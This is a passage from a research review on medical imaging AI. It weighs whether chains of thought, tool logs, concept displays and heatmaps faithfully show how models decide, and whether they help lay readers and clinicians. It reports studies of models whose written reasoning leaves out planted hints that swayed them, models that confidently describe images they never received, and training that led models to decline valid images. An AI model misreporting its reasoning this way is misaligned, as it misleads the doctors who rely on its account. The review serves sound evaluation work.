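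A model given edited reasoning may also take the answer from it without following the argument. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged only 10.7 words, so it often came close to stating the answer. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghbal Asl and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem with 50 recoloured photographs and misleading hints. A general-purpose model got 3 answers right after its own misled reasoning, and 30 when the researchers replaced that reasoning with what it had written without the hints. It got 38 right when given only the answer from the attempt without hints, and 1 when given the reasoning from that attempt with the part that identified the answer removed. The remaining text was mostly generic, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from more informative steps.

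Bhowal and Mahanta's results are therefore good evidence that the answers often depend on the finding written just before them. They are weaker evidence that the earlier steps led the model to that finding, and they don't establish that the finding came from the image.

### Changing or removing the image

Image edits are better suited to that last question. In *VFaith*, Yu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) edited everyday and scientific pictures to change the detail that determined the answer, for example by replacing one famous statue with another. All the models had to write out their reasoning. Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 89.0 percent on the original pictures to 82.8 percent on the edited ones, and the accuracy of the open model InternVL3-78B fell from 78.3 to 60.4 percent. When Gemini 2.5 got an edited version wrong after answering the original correctly, it repeated the old answer 86 percent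 of the time. These models are now more than a year old, but the result shows that a model can write out its reasoning and still give the answer that fit the picture before it was edited.

Bhowal and Mahanta describe chest X-ray experiments by Moll and colleagues (2025), who added a fake opinion from a radiologist, a leaked answer or a box drawn on the image. The added text changed the explanations more than the visual cues did, and the quality of an explanation poorly predicted the accuracy of the answer.

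Editing medical images well is difficult. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), physicians checked images that software had edited to remove a lesion. The model reported no lesion in any of the 10 images they judged clean, but it reported one in 4 of the 13 images where part of the lesion remained. Without the physicians' check, those four answers might have looked like failures to use the image.

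A model can also point to the right evidence while its diagnosis is unstable. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) asked models to name the slices of a scan containing the important lesions. When the images or prompts were changed, the models named much the same slices, but their diagnoses often flipped. A doctor who checked those slices might find the lesion and trust a diagnosis that a small change to the image or prompt would have reversed.

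A model's text is most clearly disconnected from the image when no image was provided. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked leading models of late 2025 about missing images. On average, the models confidently described the images more than 60 percent of the time. In a separate test on six benchmarks, they kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy without the images. One of the benchmarks was VQA-RAD, which Bhowal and Mahanta used, so good results on their questions don't prove that a model relied on the scan. A chain of thought can determine the answer even when it describes an image that the model never received.

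In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), training lowered the rate of answers based on missing or wrong images from 45–88 percent to 3–18 percent, but it also made the models sometimes decline to answer when the image was valid.

### Logs of tool calls

Some imaging systems, called agents, use a language model to run other programs and combine their results. *RadAgent* (Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reports on chest CT scans. It starts from a draft by another model, works through a checklist and uses ten tools, including one that outlines organs and another that classifies disease. It also keeps a scratchpad of its findings.

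The log of tool calls is more reliable than the scratchpad. If the surrounding software saves each call and its result, the log accurately records which tool ran, on what input and with what output. An organ outline in the log is the one the tool returned, though it may not match the patient's anatomy. The language model writes the scratchpad, so it needs the same tests as any other chain of thought. For example, to make training data for another agent, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *MEISSA*, kept the original sequence of successful tool calls but had a model rewrite the reasoning around them in hindsight, once the answer was known.

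A log can help developers locate a mistake. In a case from *EviAgent* (2026), a report wrongly described fluid in the lungs and a cloudy area on the left. The log showed that a classifier had reported the fluid and that another tool had placed the cloudy area on the left, so the errors came from the tools. *CXReasonAgent* (2026) warns, however, that its agent may pass on incorrect evidence from its tools, and that nobody has yet established whether the agent itself can detect such errors.

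The language model can also disregard an accurate result. According to *EATS* (2026), the instructions for the chest X-ray agent MedRAX tell it to rely on its own visual reasoning and treat the tools as complementary. The agent in *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (2026) learns which tool to prefer for each type of question when their results conflict. A log of the results doesn't explain that preference. Disregarding a tool can be right, as when MEISSA rejected a false report of a ventilator because two other tools had found nothing. But a reader of the log can't assume every entry contributed to the answer. In SimpleMind, by contrast, the tube rule always uses the recorded positions.

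The MEISSA paper reports that replacing the images returned by the model's tools lowered its average accuracy by 6.8 percentage points with blank images and by 13.9 with random ones, so the model did use the tool results. Switching the tools off lowered accuracy by only 2.8 points. Many of the logged steps were probably unnecessary, since the model could answer most of the same questions about as well without them.

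A log of tool calls can also omit influences that didn't come from a tool. Roschewitz and colleagues planted hints such as "I think the scan shows arterial wall calcification" in the requests for 1,000 reports. RadAgent kept 83.7 percent of its originally correct findings despite false hints, compared with 58.9 percent for the model that writes RadAgent's first draft. When a hint did change a finding, RadAgent acknowledged it in its report or trace only 37.0 percent of the time, and the other model never acknowledged it.

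A model can acknowledge an influence in its reasoning and still be misled by it. Rahimiakbar and colleagues showed a general-purpose model 50 drawings of coloured shapes with marks that pointed to a wrong answer, and it chose that answer 44 times. When they added a misleading written hint, it chose the wrong answer 49 times, but the number of errors in which its reasoning mentioned neither cue fell from 40 to 6.

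## Experiments on how lay people read intermediate states

An accurate record of a decision may not help the person who reads it. The reader may not understand the entries, may assume that one entry caused the next when it only came before it, or may understand the record well and still decide no better than before. Researchers have mostly looked for these problems in people without special training, who are easier to recruit than doctors. The materials include bird photographs, emails, card games and sentences from medical reports.

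### Following the steps without judging the entries

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) is an early comparison of visual explanations, based on 19 small studies with 950 people recruited online. The studies included two networks that classify birds by their similarity to prototypes. ProtoPNet adds up the similarities, as in the design Rudin recommends, while ProtoTree uses them to choose a path through a decision tree.

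In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the names of the species so that nobody could rely on knowledge of birds.

| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| ProtoPNet prototypes | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree prototypes | 66.0% | 62.8% |

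ProtoPNet's explanations helped people somewhat to tell its correct predictions from its mistakes, but people still found more than half of the mistakes convincing. ProtoTree's explanations barely helped.

The participants understood how a decision tree works, answering 86.5 percent of the questions about a simple example correctly. But when Kim and colleagues asked them to find the first step they disagreed with in ProtoTree's explanation, they judged only 52.8 percent of the predictions correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They had trouble with the individual entries. Their ratings of how alike two image patches looked had a correlation of just 0.06 with ProtoTree's similarity scores, so an entry that meant "these two patches are similar" was correct by the network's measure but of little use to a person. SimpleMind's entries should be easier to judge, since a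 doctor can compare a point labelled "carina" with the anatomy on the X-ray.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE separates the prototypes by class and hides their activation values, so participants don't see the process the network uses. The objection is fair, and the percentages apply only to the simplified displays. But Kim and colleagues simplified ProtoTree because its 511 decision nodes had overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so showing more of the process might not have helped.

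People wanted the explanations anyway. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

Written reasoning avoids unfamiliar similarity scores, but readers still miss faults in it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave 800 people one chain of thought each, in which a vision-language model judged whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers had altered most of the chains to leave out a necessary step, contradict themselves or include an invented detail. When asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error, readers flagged 69.0 percent of the contradictions and 66.3 percent of the invented details, but only 39.4 percent of the omissions. They also flagged 15.5 percent of the sound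 chains.

Readers who missed an error rated their trust at 3.12 out of 7 on average, close to the 3.23 for sound chains, while those who noticed one gave 1.99. Confident wording such as "definitely" reduced the share of chains that readers flagged from 47.0 to 40.5 percent, without changing their trust. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have thought a missing step too obvious to need stating. Even so, people who read a blackboard could miss an important gap in the same way, because a region that no agent proposed leaves nothing on the screen to look wrong.

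### Seeing causes that are not there

Someone who understands every sentence of a chain of thought may still misjudge which sentences affected the others. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, using two language models and 15 school mathematics problems. They deleted one sentence from a model's reasoning, kept everything else and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new sentence differed in meaning from the original, the deleted sentence had influenced the original. The models always chose their most probable next word, so random variation could not cause the difference.

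The researchers then turned these results into 50 multiple-choice questions. Each showed a target sentence and four earlier ones, only one of which had influenced it. Participants also saw how the target would begin if the influential sentence were missing.

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model instead wrote a sentence beginning "So first, maybe I should find". A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that restates the sprint length, but removing that sentence made no such difference, probably because the length also appeared in the original problem.

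The 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, were right 29.0 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The best participant reached 48 percent. Scientific background, familiarity with such reasoning and time spent on a question made no detectable difference. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was correct only 40 percent of the time.

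Participants also scored higher on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, averaging 37.8 percent, than on Qwen-3's, where they averaged 20.9 percent, so some models' texts are easier to follow than others.

The test is demanding, and its definition of influence is narrow. Deleting a remark might only make the model mention the same facts in a different order, with no effect on the final answer. An important fact can also seem to have no influence if it appears twice, because the model can use the other copy. The results therefore show that people can't reliably tell from the text alone which sentence led to which, but not that they misunderstand why a model reached its answer. A doctor makes the same kind of judgement when treating one sentence of a report as the reason for the next. The experiment didn't involve images.

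A SimpleMind trace has an advantage here because its dependencies follow from written rules, so readers can calculate why the system chose one candidate kidney over another. Researchers could adapt the test by asking people which recorded measurement would reverse the choice if it changed by a given amount.

### Concepts in emails and sparrow photographs

The largest of these experiments on concept bottleneck models, by Bogani and colleagues, measured decisions directly. Their 705 participants made 6,959 classifications. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people judged which of two species a sparrow belonged to. Each person saw ten items, of which the model classified eight correctly, and received no feedback. The researchers assigned people to one of four levels of support, with these average accuracies:

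| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's label | 81% | 79% |
| The label and six fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The label and six concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

A person who copied the model would have scored 80 percent, and people given concept support scored only slightly higher. Neither form of concept support gave significantly higher overall accuracy than the label alone in either study. In the sparrow study, though, both forms significantly improved accuracy over no support, while the label alone did not.

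The emails provide the clearest sign that concepts help people catch mistakes. When the model was wrong, people with fixed concepts were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for those who saw only the label. With two wrong labels per person, that is about one more mistake caught for every four people. The 68 percent did not differ significantly from the accuracy of people with no support, so the concepts may mainly have kept readers from being misled by the label. In the sparrow study, the groups did not differ significantly on the model's mistakes.

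Most users who changed concepts did so sensibly. In the sparrow study, they changed 33 percent of the wrongly detected concepts and 5 percent of the correct ones. For emails, they changed 22 percent of the wrong concepts and 9 percent of the correct ones, perhaps because it is harder to agree on whether an email has an "operational tone" than on whether a bird has a striped chest.

Changing concepts was associated with better decisions only in the sparrow study, where people were right 88 percent of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79 percent when they changed none. In the email study, the figures were 82 and 83 percent. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the sparrow study). Excluding those 30 raised the sparrow group's accuracy to 86 percent, significantly above that of the group with labels only.

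That last comparison is weaker than the others because the people who used the controls chose to do so and may have been more careful anyway. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding inactive users did not improve results similarly in the email study. This makes carefulness a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since careful people might gain more in an unfamiliar task.

The sparrow study also excluded 130 people without support for failing an attention check, but only 9 people with adjustable concepts. If the excluded people would have classified birds badly, removing them raised the unaided score and made the concepts look less helpful than they were.

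The display left out part of the model's reasoning. It showed each concept as a blue box if the model had detected it and a grey box if not, but the label also depended on how strongly the model had detected each concept. The instructions warned that the same boxes could lead to different labels.

Two of the six sparrow concepts also had misleading names. The researchers renamed concepts to make them easier to understand, and "brown crown" became "crested head", which the instructions defined as a raised tuft of feathers. But the network had learned this concept from labels for colour, so a participant who saw no tuft and switched the concept off was correcting something the network had never learned to detect. The other misleading name, "warm-coloured eyebrow", replaced a label for the nape, the back of the neck. People still decided better with these concepts than without support, so the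 improvement isn't evidence that the names were right.

Visible concept errors may also lead people to reject a correct answer. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow study, Bogani and colleagues looked only at birds the model had labelled correctly. With fixed concepts, each additional concept error multiplied the odds that a participant gave the right answer by 0.72. With adjustable concepts, the odds did not fall. The difference between the groups was significant (*p* = 0.042), but the finding is tentative because neither group's trend was significant by itself and no bird had more than two errors. The reaction would be understandable, since a false reason is grounds for doubt and people cannot check whether the error matters when the concepts are fixed.

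Overall trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. However, people who had actually changed concepts agreed less strongly that the system could outperform a novice than people who saw only the label. The median ratings out of 7 were 3.5 and 4, respectively, for emails, and 4 and 5 for sparrows.

### Agreement with a blackjack adviser

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of blackjack, a game with a known best move. They received advice from a concept bottleneck model in 14 of the games. The concepts included the total value of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. Half of the players used a model whose recommended moves were correct in 98.9 percent of test hands, and the other half used one that was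 correct in 81.3 percent. Within each half, some saw only the recommended move, some also saw the concepts, and others could change the concepts with sliders.

Only 23 of the 52 people with sliders used them. On moves where they did, they agreed with the model 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 77.1 percent for all other moves. Furby and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of trust, but they counted a player as agreeing if the chosen move matched the model's recommendation either before or after the player adjusted the sliders. Agreement with the first recommendation was 76.7 percent, almost the same as on other moves. Much of the increase could therefore have come from players adjusting the sliders until the model recommended what they already wanted to do, in which case the model's agreement would be poor evidence that the move was good.

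Using the sliders did not significantly improve the players' accuracy. Among players with the less accurate model and no heatmaps, those who used the sliders averaged 84.3 percent accuracy, compared with 75.7 percent for those who didn't. But the two groups together had only about 13 people, and they chose for themselves whether to use the sliders.

Seeing the concepts without being able to change them had a clearer effect. Accuracy rose from 84.6 to 91.0 percent for the accurate model and from 78.1 to 81.4 percent for the other. The combined result was just significant in a one-sided test for improvement (*p* = 0.042), but would have missed the usual threshold in a two-sided test, which also allows for harm. Bogani and colleagues add that the sliders may have confused people, because a player can't easily interpret a value of 0.6 for a yes-or-no fact about the cards.

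### Reasons that readers could reject

Explanations can help people most when they expose a bad reason behind a prediction. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology reports* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2019 experiment in which 4,302 people judged whether sentences from reports on the ear described something normal or abnormal. One group had no help, another saw a prediction from simple text-classification software, and a third also saw the words that had counted most towards the prediction. For a sentence about a clear ear canal and a normal eardrum, those words were "normal" and "clear".

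The researchers took the majority answer of three readers for each sentence. For sentences that the unaided group had judged wrongly, the explanation raised accuracy from 76.4 to 88.9 percent when the software was right, and from 25 to 50 percent when the software was also wrong. For sentences that the unaided group had judged correctly, the explanation made no significant difference.

The second improvement is more interesting because explaining a wrong answer might have made that answer more persuasive. The software sometimes listed words such as "left" and "canal" as reasons for labeling a sentence abnormal. Even a lay reader can see that these words only indicate which part of the body the sentence describes, and may then reread the sentence.

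The experiment can't show that anyone changed their mind, because the unaided answers came from different people. The result for shared mistakes is also based on few cases. Only 184 of the 1,048 combined judgements concerned sentences that the unaided group had got wrong, and the software was right about many of those. According to the abstract, explanations helped more when the software was confident, but the regression results show a significant benefit only when its confidence was low. A benefit at low confidence would make sense if readers need reasons most when a prediction is doubtful.

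The task also suited this kind of explanation unusually well, because the sentence contained everything a reader needed to judge the reason, and most people know what "normal" means. But when the reason is a record of the carina's position, only someone who can read an X-ray can reject it.

### What lay readers cannot show about experts

Experts might therefore gain more from a record than these participants did. A bird specialist might have noticed more of ProtoTree's mistakes, and Kim and colleagues call for tests with experts in real applications.

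Experts might also gain less, because they make fewer mistakes that a record could help them correct. Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts help most when people are unsure of their own answer. Genc and colleagues likewise found a significant benefit only for sentences that unaided readers had little confidence about. A radiologist who is sure of a diagnosis may never look at the concepts. Furby and colleagues suspect that their blackjack players followed the model when unsure, and report a different pattern of agreement among dermatology experts. We can't tell from lay results which of these effects would be stronger in a hospital.

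Medical knowledge lets a doctor judge whether a finding in a record is true, but it may not help the doctor judge whether the software used that finding. Participants in the experiment by Levy and colleagues knew enough mathematics to check every step, but they could barely identify which sentences had mattered.

The conditions of the experiments also differ from those of hospital work. Bogani and colleagues told participants that blindly trusting the model could lead to errors, offered a bonus to the most accurate, and made one in five labels wrong. A doctor whose software is wrong on one X-ray in a hundred has less reason to stay alert, and may have only seconds to look at the record. The doctor may also know the patient's history, which can reveal an error that neither the image nor the record would.

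## Experiments on clinicians' decisions

### Wrong advice without an explanation

Doctors follow wrong advice from software too, even in their own speciality. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on the BI-RADS scale, which rates how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

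| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted bad advice best, but even they got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the advice was wrong. Almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than with software in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the percentages don't predict what would happen in a hospital.

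Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine. Training may not protect physicians from wrong advice. In a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, some received a language model's suggestions with errors planted in three of six cases. They reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

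A rating alone gives a radiologist no reasoning to check against the image. An explanation might make wrong advice easier to recognise. To test this, researchers need to give some clinicians the advice alone and others the same advice with its explanation, and to report the results for right and wrong advice separately. Otherwise they can't tell whether an improvement came from the advice or the explanation, or whether agreeing more with the advice led to better decisions. Few experiments meet both conditions.

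### Skin diagnoses from named features

The most relevant experiments use systems that compute a diagnosis from named features. Furby and colleagues, who ran the blackjack experiment, also gave a real concept bottleneck model to 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology, some of them consultants and some trainees. Each doctor diagnosed ten photographs as either melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". All the doctors could see the concept values and change them with sliders, and half also saw heatmaps. The model diagnosed 70 percent of the photographs correctly.

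The 12 clinicians made 120 diagnoses. In the 88 cases where they left the concepts unchanged, they agreed with the model's first diagnosis 81.8 percent of the time, compared with 65.6 percent in the 32 cases where they changed at least one concept. Furby and colleagues note that 65.6 percent is close to the model's accuracy. They infer that using the sliders helped clinicians trust the model to the right degree, and that clinicians who didn't use them trusted it too much.

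That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The clinicians chose when to use the sliders, and someone who already doubts a diagnosis has more reason to investigate it, so doubt could explain both the use of the sliders and the lower agreement. These 32 cases also came from only seven clinicians, and the reported significance (*p* = 0.03 in a one-sided test) is about what a test would give if it treated the 120 diagnoses as independent.

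Agreeing with a model as often as it is right also doesn't mean agreeing with it *when* it is right. A clinician who accepts seven of ten diagnoses might accept the seven correct ones, or only four of those and all three wrong ones. Furby and colleagues don't report the two kinds separately, but the overall figures allow an estimate because there were only two possible diagnoses. Let *r* be the share of right diagnoses that the clinicians accepted and *w* the share of wrong ones. They agreed with the model's first diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time and were themselves correct 78.3 percent of the time, so

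0.7*r* + 0.3*w* = 0.775 and 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.783.

The solution is *r* ≈ 0.90 and *w* ≈ 0.49, meaning that clinicians who saw the concepts accepted about nine in ten of the model's right diagnoses and about half of its wrong ones. It is unclear how much of this was over-reliance, because no group worked without the model or without the concepts. Some clinicians might have made the same mistakes unaided.

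The clinicians' changes to the sliders generally made the concept values more accurate but did not improve the model's diagnoses overall. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered a diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model weighs the concepts differently than dermatologists do. If so, a doctor can correct the concept values and still get the same wrong diagnosis.

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, made the comparison that this experiment lacks, with 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists or trainees. Their system looks in magnified photographs of skin for named features, such as "grey patterns" or black dots at the edge of a mole, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two that are signs of melanoma. The features are real intermediate results, and the rule is about as simple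 as the tube checker's. The display also outlined where the system had supposedly found each feature, but those outlines came from Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method.

The display did not always show clinicians every feature that a diagnosis was based on. It showed each feature that the system had detected with high certainty or, if there was none, only the most certain feature. A melanoma diagnosis based on two uncertain features could therefore appear with just one of them.

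Each clinician diagnosed the same 15 images three times, at least two weeks apart. They worked alone the first time, saw the system's diagnosis the second time, and saw the diagnosis and its features the third time. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of accuracy for melanomas and accuracy for harmless moles.

| Measure | Alone | With the diagnosis | With the diagnosis and features |
|---|---|---|---|
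| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the system's diagnosis. Adding the features raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, which was not significant, but it significantly raised agreement with the system. Agreement with its wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 points, though the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9. The system was about 81 percent accurate, so each clinician saw only about three wrong diagnoses.

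If the rise in agreement with wrong diagnoses was real, it helps explain why accuracy barely changed. At that error rate, the overall figures imply that clinicians' agreement with correct diagnoses rose from about 80 to 82 percent. The extra agreement with wrong diagnoses would have cancelled more than half of that benefit.

Chanda and colleagues emphasise a larger effect on attitudes, reporting that the features increased clinicians' trust in the system's decisions by 17.5 percent and confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3 percent. The average ratings changed much less. Trust rose only slightly, from about 6.7 to 7.0 on a scale from 1 to 10, or roughly 3.5 percent. The 17.5 percent figure is probably an average of the percentage changes for individual images, which gives extra weight to increases from low ratings. If a doctor's trust rises from 2 to 4 on one image and falls from 4 to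 2 on another, the average rating stays the same, but the average percentage change is +25 percent.

The clinicians also didn't adjust their trust to the strength of the evidence. The display labelled the evidence for each feature as strong or weaker, yet average trust was 6.95 when the system was certain and 6.96 when it wasn't. Trust depended more on whether the system's reasons resembled the clinician's own. When both diagnosed melanoma, trust increased with the overlap between the features they chose, although the correlation was modest (0.23). An explanation that matches a doctor's own reasons seems plausible, but if the doctor and the system have misread the same feature, the match makes the mistake look better supported.

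For harmless moles, the system's most common reason was "melanoma simulator", a mole that looks like a melanoma. The dermatologists who labelled the training images knew the correct diagnoses, and one of them chose this term for most of the harmless moles. The term therefore reflects knowledge of the diagnosis as well as what the image shows. A doctor can look for grey patterns, but can only call a mole a melanoma simulator after deciding that it isn't a melanoma. Many participants disagreed with this reason, and for harmless moles the relation between trust and shared reasons was slightly negative.

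Every clinician saw the explained version last, after seeing the same images twice, so some of the extra confidence may have come from familiarity. Results also differed between clinicians, which the average does not show. Those with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification, gained slightly more from the features. The group that rarely practised it did best with the diagnosis alone and lost the most accuracy when the features appeared. This fits Chen and colleagues' argument that a display can be transparent to one reader and not to another.

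### Explanations that did not come from the model

In a lung scan study, the explanation looked like a list of intermediate results but had a different origin. For *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* (2024), Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues recruited 20 radiologists and trainees from seven Dutch hospitals. Each assessed seven CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be early cancers, first alone and then with the output of a real AI model. The model marked nodules and classified each as benign or malignant.

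Half of the participants also saw each nodule's diameter, solidity, margin and location, as an explanation of the classification. Two expert radiologists, not the model, had written these descriptions, but the participants didn't know this.

Trust fell significantly in the group with explanations and did not change significantly in the other group. Some radiologists had noticed that nodules with similar descriptions received different predictions. Ewals and colleagues suggest that the loss of trust may have been appropriate, because the model may be inconsistent. But different predictions for similar descriptions can't establish that, since the model never used the descriptions. It may have responded consistently to something in the scans that the descriptions left out.

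The radiologists had noticed a real problem, because the stated reasons did not account for the predictions. They could see this by comparing several nodules. Any one of the explanations would probably have looked reasonable by itself, since experts had written it. Doctors can therefore question an explanation without access to the software by checking whether cases with the same stated reasons get the same verdict. This check can reveal that something is missing from the explanation or wrong with the model, but it can't show which of the two is the case.

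The fall in trust had little visible effect on decisions. After seeing the AI output, the radiologists changed the number of nodules they reported in 27 of 140 assessments, their estimate of cancer risk in 32 and their follow-up advice in 12. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they made changes, though a study with ten people in each group could easily miss a moderate difference. Seven of the 12 changes in follow-up advice corrected a mistake and one introduced a mistake, but Ewals and colleagues don't report these separately for the two groups. The study therefore can't show whether the explanations affected over-reliance.

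### Heatmaps as reasons and as directions

The best result for explanations comes from post-hoc ones. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked radiologists whether chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. They randomly assigned each radiologist to see either a real AI model's score for each X-ray or the same score with a heatmap. Each radiologist made 50 assessments, for a total of 5,650. Those with heatmaps performed 4.7 percentage points better (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). In a parallel experiment, factory workers inspecting electronic products for defects gained 7.7 points.

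The benefit seems to have come from the behaviour that explanations are supposed to encourage. In the experiment, experts with heatmaps more often followed the AI when it was right and more often overruled it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues quote this finding in their defence of post-hoc methods.

The gain is modest but would matter in practice. Only seven of the 50 X-rays showed a lesion, and the experiment gave lesions and clear X-rays equal weight. If the whole gain came from finding lesions, three radiologists with heatmaps would together have found about two more lesions than three without. If it came entirely from avoiding false alarms, each radiologist with heatmaps would have raised about four fewer false alarms on the 43 clear X-rays.

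It is less certain that the radiologists did better because they understood the model. They could infer from a low score that the model suspected a lesion somewhere in the image, and the heatmap also showed them where. Lung lesions are often small and easy to overlook, so knowing where to look is useful in itself. If the radiologists found nothing there, they had grounds to overrule the score. The heatmap therefore gives the radiologist information that the score doesn't, although Senoner and colleagues argue that it adds none from the AI's perspective, because the predictions stay the same. Comparing the heatmap with a simple arrow pointing to the suspected lesion would help separate the value of the location from the value of the explanation.

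A heatmap is less useful to clinicians who have already found the abnormality and think the map points to the wrong place. In *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) tested 12 British radiographers qualified to write diagnostic reports. Each examined 18 sets of X-rays of the arm, hand or shoulder and made a diagnosis. They then saw a heatmap from a real neural network, followed by the network's verdict of normal or abnormal.

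The radiographers made 144 judgements on images where they saw an abnormality. They found that the heatmap did not overlap the abnormality at all in 66 of these and matched its location completely in only 32. Yet the network's diagnosis matched the majority's in 26 of the 30 examinations. Trust correlated more strongly with agreement with the heatmap (0.58) than with agreement with the diagnosis (0.37). An imprecise heatmap can apparently reduce trust in a system even when its diagnoses are acceptable.

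The radiographers said that they would change their minds in only two of 216 responses and that they might in another 35. This suggests that they rarely relied too much on the AI, but also that it had little opportunity to correct a mistake. In two of the four examinations where the network's answer differed from the majority's, all or nearly all of the radiographers rejected it outright.

That isn't good evidence that the radiographers could recognise wrong advice. Rainey and colleagues had no independent diagnoses for the X-rays and treated the majority's opinion as correct. If the network had noticed a fracture that most radiographers missed, the study would have counted the network as wrong. The radiographers had also committed to a diagnosis before they saw any AI output, and they reported what they would do without having to act on it.

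### Breathing-tube measurements without a verdict

Some systems show doctors intermediate results and leave the decision to them. Novak and colleagues (2025) tested one such system, GE HealthCare's Critical Care Suite, on the same task as SimpleMind's tube checker. The software outlines the breathing tube on a chest X-ray, marks the tip and the carina, and displays the distance between them. It doesn't indicate whether the position is correct.

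Eighteen clinicians and radiographers from four British hospitals classified about 400 X-rays, first without help and then, after a four-week break, with the overlay. Like SimpleMind, the study defined a correct tip position as 3 to 7 cm above the carina. It classed a tube as critically misplaced if the tip was less than 2 cm or more than 8 cm above the carina.

| X-rays | Correct without the overlay | Correct with the overlay |
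|---|---|---|
| All | 73.6% | 77.4% |
| All critically misplaced tubes | 79.3% | 89.0% |
| Critically misplaced, too high | 52.0% | 77.5% |
| Critically misplaced, too low | 88.9% | 93.1% |

The overlay helped most with badly misplaced tubes, where a mistake would be most dangerous, and it did not slow the readers, who took about 36 seconds per image in both rounds. It probably helped more with these tubes because small measurement errors don't change their classification. If the tip is 9 cm above the carina, the classification stays the same even if the software is off by half a centimetre, but at 3.1 cm, a 2 mm error can cause a correctly placed tube to be classified as misplaced.

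This experiment is the closest to how SimpleMind's record might be used, because the marked points and the distance are the system's own results. A doctor learns more from a measurement than from a verdict, since 3.1 cm and 5 cm are both acceptable but only 3.1 cm is close to the limit.

But Novak and colleagues compared the overlay with no AI. A message of just "correct", "too high" or "too low" might have helped as much or more, so the experiment can't separate the value of the measurements from the value of the software's accuracy. They also don't report separate results for X-rays on which the software marked the tip or the carina in the wrong place. Those results would probably be useful, because readers with the overlay were slightly more often highly confident when they wrongly classified a well-placed tube as misplaced.

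The conditions were more favourable than in an intensive care unit, because almost half of the tubes were misplaced and the readers had no interruptions. Everyone used the overlay in the second round, so practice might explain part of the improvement, although Novak and colleagues saw no sign that accuracy rose as readers worked through the images.

### Why the results disagree

Results are just as mixed across larger collections of experiments. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each, which excludes most of the smaller experiments above. Thirteen of the studies measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that performance got worse. One of the six that found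 no effect from explanations was a randomised survey by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) on diagnosing hospital patients, in which wrong advice did lower performance.

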